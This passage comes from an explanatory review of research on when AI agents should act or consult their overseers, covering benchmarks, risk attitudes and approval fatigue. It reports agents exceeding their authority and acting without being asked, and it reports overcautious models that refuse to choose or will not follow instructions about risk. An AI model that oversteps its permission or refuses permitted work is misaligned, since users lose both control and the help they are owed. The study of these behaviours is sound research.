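Nearly all the models moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect sizes are unreliable. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

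The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. In one pair of scenarios, the agent could move a meeting to 3 pm. The user had asked for this in one scenario, but in the other had only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts. Models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. The request mattered less to the three people who labelled the scenarios. The share of their votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%, and a majority would still have let the agent act in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models.

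A model can agree with the human labels without responding to the features that matter. To show this, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that asks or requests information when certain words appear and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the human majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, at 73.4%, but did not change its decision in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes.

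### Whose threshold counts as correct

The human labels are an uncertain standard. The three annotators, all computer-science students, were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score changes by up to 25 points depending on which annotator it is compared with.

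This suggests that no single threshold is correct for all overseers. But each annotator judged each scenario only once, so some of the disagreement could be carelessness. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) provides better evidence of real differences between people. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan asked fifteen people to imagine being a particular shopper and to say, for each purchase, whether an agent should refrain from buying, confirm first or buy automatically. The purchases differed in product information, return policy, price and time pressure.

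After learning from 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple program predicted their answers to new cases with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. If people had answered carelessly, their earlier answers would not have predicted the later ones this well. Shimizu and colleagues also tried sixteen language models, each with five standing instructions that ranged from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match". Even the best of these 80 combinations for each person did worse than the simple program.

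Many of the models went further than people would allow. They bought items that suited the shopper poorly, and bought when their own reports listed important product information as missing. The human standard has limits because the participants were playing roles and two were study authors, but the main patterns remained when Shimizu and colleagues excluded those two.

The line that the program learned for clothing did not carry over to hotel bookings. This is a problem for any agent meant to learn its overseer's caution in one area and apply it in another. The line also combines different reasons for caution, as the warehouse operator's veto threshold does. Someone who wants to confirm a final-sale purchase might hate wasting money, dislike risk or distrust the seller, and the program does not need to find out which.

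### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally asked 48 of the questions in five formats meant to be equivalent: the original menu, the same options in a different order, a shorter version, a version written like a policy, and an open question. The format changed how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4.2 points, but it changed how often GPT-OSS-20B acted by 52.5 points. Raising the stakes had about as large an effect on GPT-OSS-20B, so a developer could mistake an effect of wording for a well-judged response to risk.

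All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged the same scenarios. For the task, Pochampally gave them simulated tools and no proposed action, and they could still ask the user a question at any time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Some of this drop may be harmless, since a model that builds its own action can choose one that needs no permission. But this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the models called the originally proposed tool in 60% to 84% of cases, and two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls carried out the intended action. The two tests also differed in format and in whether they mentioned permission, and Pochampally's data can't show which difference mattered. Whatever the cause, a model's judgements about proposed actions are not a reliable way to estimate how often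 it will consult a user.

Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Unauthorised actions were less common among agents that asked the user first.

When an agent asked, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then called the tool in 117 of 120 cases where it had simply requested permission, but in only a third of the cases where it had asked about timing. The off-switch game assumes that the human answers yes or no to one clear proposal, but a real agent's question may combine a request for permission with a choice between alternatives.

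The models did far better when a written policy determined the right decision. Three of them averaged 97.3% to 100% accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also made every decision correctly in 17 retail situations that Pochampally adapted from another benchmark. So an overseer who can state her threshold as a rule may get reliable behaviour from a model that would otherwise guess it badly. But the rule helps only in cases it covers, which is the difficulty Russell raised about fixed objectives.

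### Answering under stated penalties

An overseer might instead tell the agent how bad a mistake would be and leave it to work out when to hold back. Researchers have tested this mostly with exam questions, where a model can answer or decline. If a correct answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and declining earns zero, answering pays when the chance of being right is at least

L / (R + L).

This is the operator's threshold again, with a wrong answer in place of a hazardous rack.

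*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on four-option graduate-level science questions, with a range of rewards and penalties. It also tested them on a gambling task in which one of four boxes held a prize. The chance of success is always 25%, so the model should open a box whenever the confidence needed to justify opening one is below 25%.

| Points if right / wrong | Confidence needed | Declined science questions | Declined to open a box |
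|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | never pays | 6–42% | 93–99% |
| +1 / −8 | 89% | 5–22% | 97–100% |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | 4–16% | 98–100% |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 4–6% | 2–8% |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 3–6% | 0–5% |
| +1 / 0 | always pays | 1–2% | 0% |

The models handled the boxes almost perfectly but did badly on the science questions, answering most of them even when no answer could earn anything. In the samples Wu and colleagues read, the models calculated expected values in 95 of 100 gambling cases but only 4 of 100 science questions. One model was 95% confident in its answer to a science question and faced a penalty of 8 for being wrong. It reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55 on average. According to *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the models have the necessary skills but don't combine them unprompted. Their scores improved when solving the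 question, estimating confidence and choosing whether to answer were separate steps.

Newer models had a similar problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined to answer, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

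Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, to the confidence it had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. They interpret this as a gap between models' estimates of their uncertainty and how they act on those estimates. But all the improved scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence estimates were part of the problem, since it stated an average confidence of 89% and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average.

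Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of stating a confidence threshold from the effect of explicitly offering the option to abstain. Moon told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make the models decline more often.

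Moon's comparison shows that the model mainly reacted to the offer, though a developer who saw only the rise from 20% to 91% might think it had become appropriately careful. An agent with a prominent "ask the user" button might likewise ask much more often without asking at the right times.

Small models may be unusually bad at this. In work by Adam Kalai and colleagues, which Moon cites, four frontier models declined more often as the required confidence rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always declines. Declining an exam question is also simpler than consulting an overseer, who may have information the agent lacks, but in both cases the agent needs to compare its chance of being wrong with a threshold.

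If separate software applies the confidence threshold, raising the threshold can never make the system answer more often. Moon tried this using the probability a model gave that its own answer was true, corrected with labelled questions. At a threshold of 50%, the system answered 46% of questions and scored better than models that were given the option to reply "I abstain", which answered 7%. When Moon applied the correction from one set of questions to a harder set, at a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than one that never answers.

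Long tasks may make such estimates even less useful. Lin and colleagues followed agents for up to 50 steps and found that their stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. An external threshold therefore needs testing at the stage of the task where the agent will use it.

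### The model's attitude in place of the overseer's

Even an agent that estimates probabilities well needs some attitude to risk. If it has no evidence of the overseer's attitude, it may act on its own default. That default then works like a Bayesian prior, except that nobody chose it with this overseer in mind.

Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a coin flip for 20 tokens or none, and the results show how much the default can matter. When choosing for a human, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral and Kimi K3 was the most cautious. If Kimi K3 were equally cautious in the warehouse, it would accept a sure 195 instead of a coin flip between 0 and +500, well below the answers of the exponential operator (241) and the tail-watcher (235). Switching models could therefore change a decision more than switching between these two operators would. Four of the models chose alike for a human and for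 themselves, so their own risk attitude was also their guess about the human's.

Training can change the default unintentionally. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and then trained five of them further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The clearest change was in a small Mistral model. In one task, it could invest any part of $10 in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar invested earns about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor would put in all $10. The model invested $5.65 before the extra training and $1.05 after it. With $100 to invest, its average investment fell from $58.75 to zero.

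Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They also found that instructions could not easily reverse the effect. The original Mistral model invested $8.16 when told to love risk and $1.78 when told to avoid it, but the retrained model invested nothing under either instruction. The retrained model may be strongly averse to risk, or the training may have made it less responsive to instructions about investing. In either case, an overseer could not correct the model's default by telling it that she is willing to take risks.

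Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's models became less cautious over successive generations, moving towards risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 valued the coin flip at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as neutral. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could explain their reasoning or see all the offers together. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the coin flip's average payoff and choose the higher number. This would make their answers more consistent, but Holt and Laury's lottery choices show that most people are not risk-neutral.

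Anthropic's models did not follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models in the study, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less predictable. Whether it saw the offers together or separately changed its valuation by about 1.5 tokens, while the same change had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. (Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "more stable" at one point, but their figures measure variation, so they show the reverse.)

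Models can be more cautious in realistic scenarios than in plain gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues found that some models firmly avoided results such as a bridge closure or a bank seizure, however the question was worded. Small changes in wording had much more effect when a bad result only meant less revenue or fewer trips. In some of these cases, adding "your goal is to maximize" a certain quantity was enough to change the model's attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that some models keep a characteristic attitude across simulated drone flights, medical triage and investment.

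### Telling a model what the overseer is like

The obvious remedy is to describe the overseer's attitude to risk in the prompt. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied how far roles and instructions can change a model's risk aversion. Models such as DeepSeek Reasoner matched human behaviour in some respects but differed notably in others.

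A model may also apply an instruction about risk where it should have no effect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) put language models into sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, whatever her attitude to risk. The models bid too low by 2.67 on average. Telling them to be risk-averse increased the shortfall to 4.71, whereas a risk-averse utility function would not have changed their bids. Telling Claude to seek risk made it bid 8.40 too high. A warehouse robot told that its operator is "cautious" might similarly refuse a retrieval whose outcome is certain, even though her attitude to risk is irrelevant there.

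In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT described itself as a moderately aggressive investor, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. All three changed their risk scores when given a person's age, wealth, experience or risk tolerance. So a model can adjust to a description of a client, but its default will probably still matter where the description leaves something out.

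Models can also rely too heavily on what the client says about herself. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that the investments models recommended depended mainly on the client's self-reported risk tolerance and barely on her other circumstances. A human adviser has to consider both how willing a client is to take risks and how much she can afford to lose. A client who says she is comfortable with risk but needs her savings next year should probably not put them all in shares.

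None of these tests required a model to learn an unknown user's attitude to risk from her behaviour. The test by Shimizu and colleagues came closest, and the program that succeeded at it was a simple one trained on each person's own labels. The program predicted whether a person would permit an action, which is often enough for familiar decisions, but it did not identify the reasons that would let an agent handle unfamiliar ones.

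### Approvals in everyday use

People tend to say they want agents that do much of the work but leave the final decision to them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work tasks. Their willingness to delegate varied greatly between areas, and many wanted to keep oversight or final approval even when the AI did most of a task. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

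Current coding agents use fairly crude methods to decide when to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, the software interrupts whenever the agent tries to take certain actions, such as running a terminal command. In the other, the agent's developer instructs the model to ask for help. Neither is usually adapted to the individual programmer, who may want strict control over some files and very little over others. Programmers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. *Hedwig* therefore recommends that software enforce the user's firm limits and that the model use its judgement for the rest. This fits DelegationBench's results, in which models followed explicit rules well and were least predictable when they had to guess what the user would allow.

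Frequent requests can also make approvals less meaningful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners. One paid less attention to permission requests as they became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought in a rush to finish something. Several did not always read the agent's explanations, which could be too long or take too much effort to read.

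An agent that learns from such approvals can badly misjudge its overseer. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be bold and approve everything, or careful and approve only 20% of the risky requests she reads. After five approvals, the agent would be more than 99.9% sure that she is bold. But if a careful overseer approves 70% of risky requests without reading them, she approves 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76% overall, and five approvals should make the agent only about 80% sure. I made up these rates, but an agent would need to estimate how often its overseer reads its requests before it could treat her approval as evidence of what she wants.
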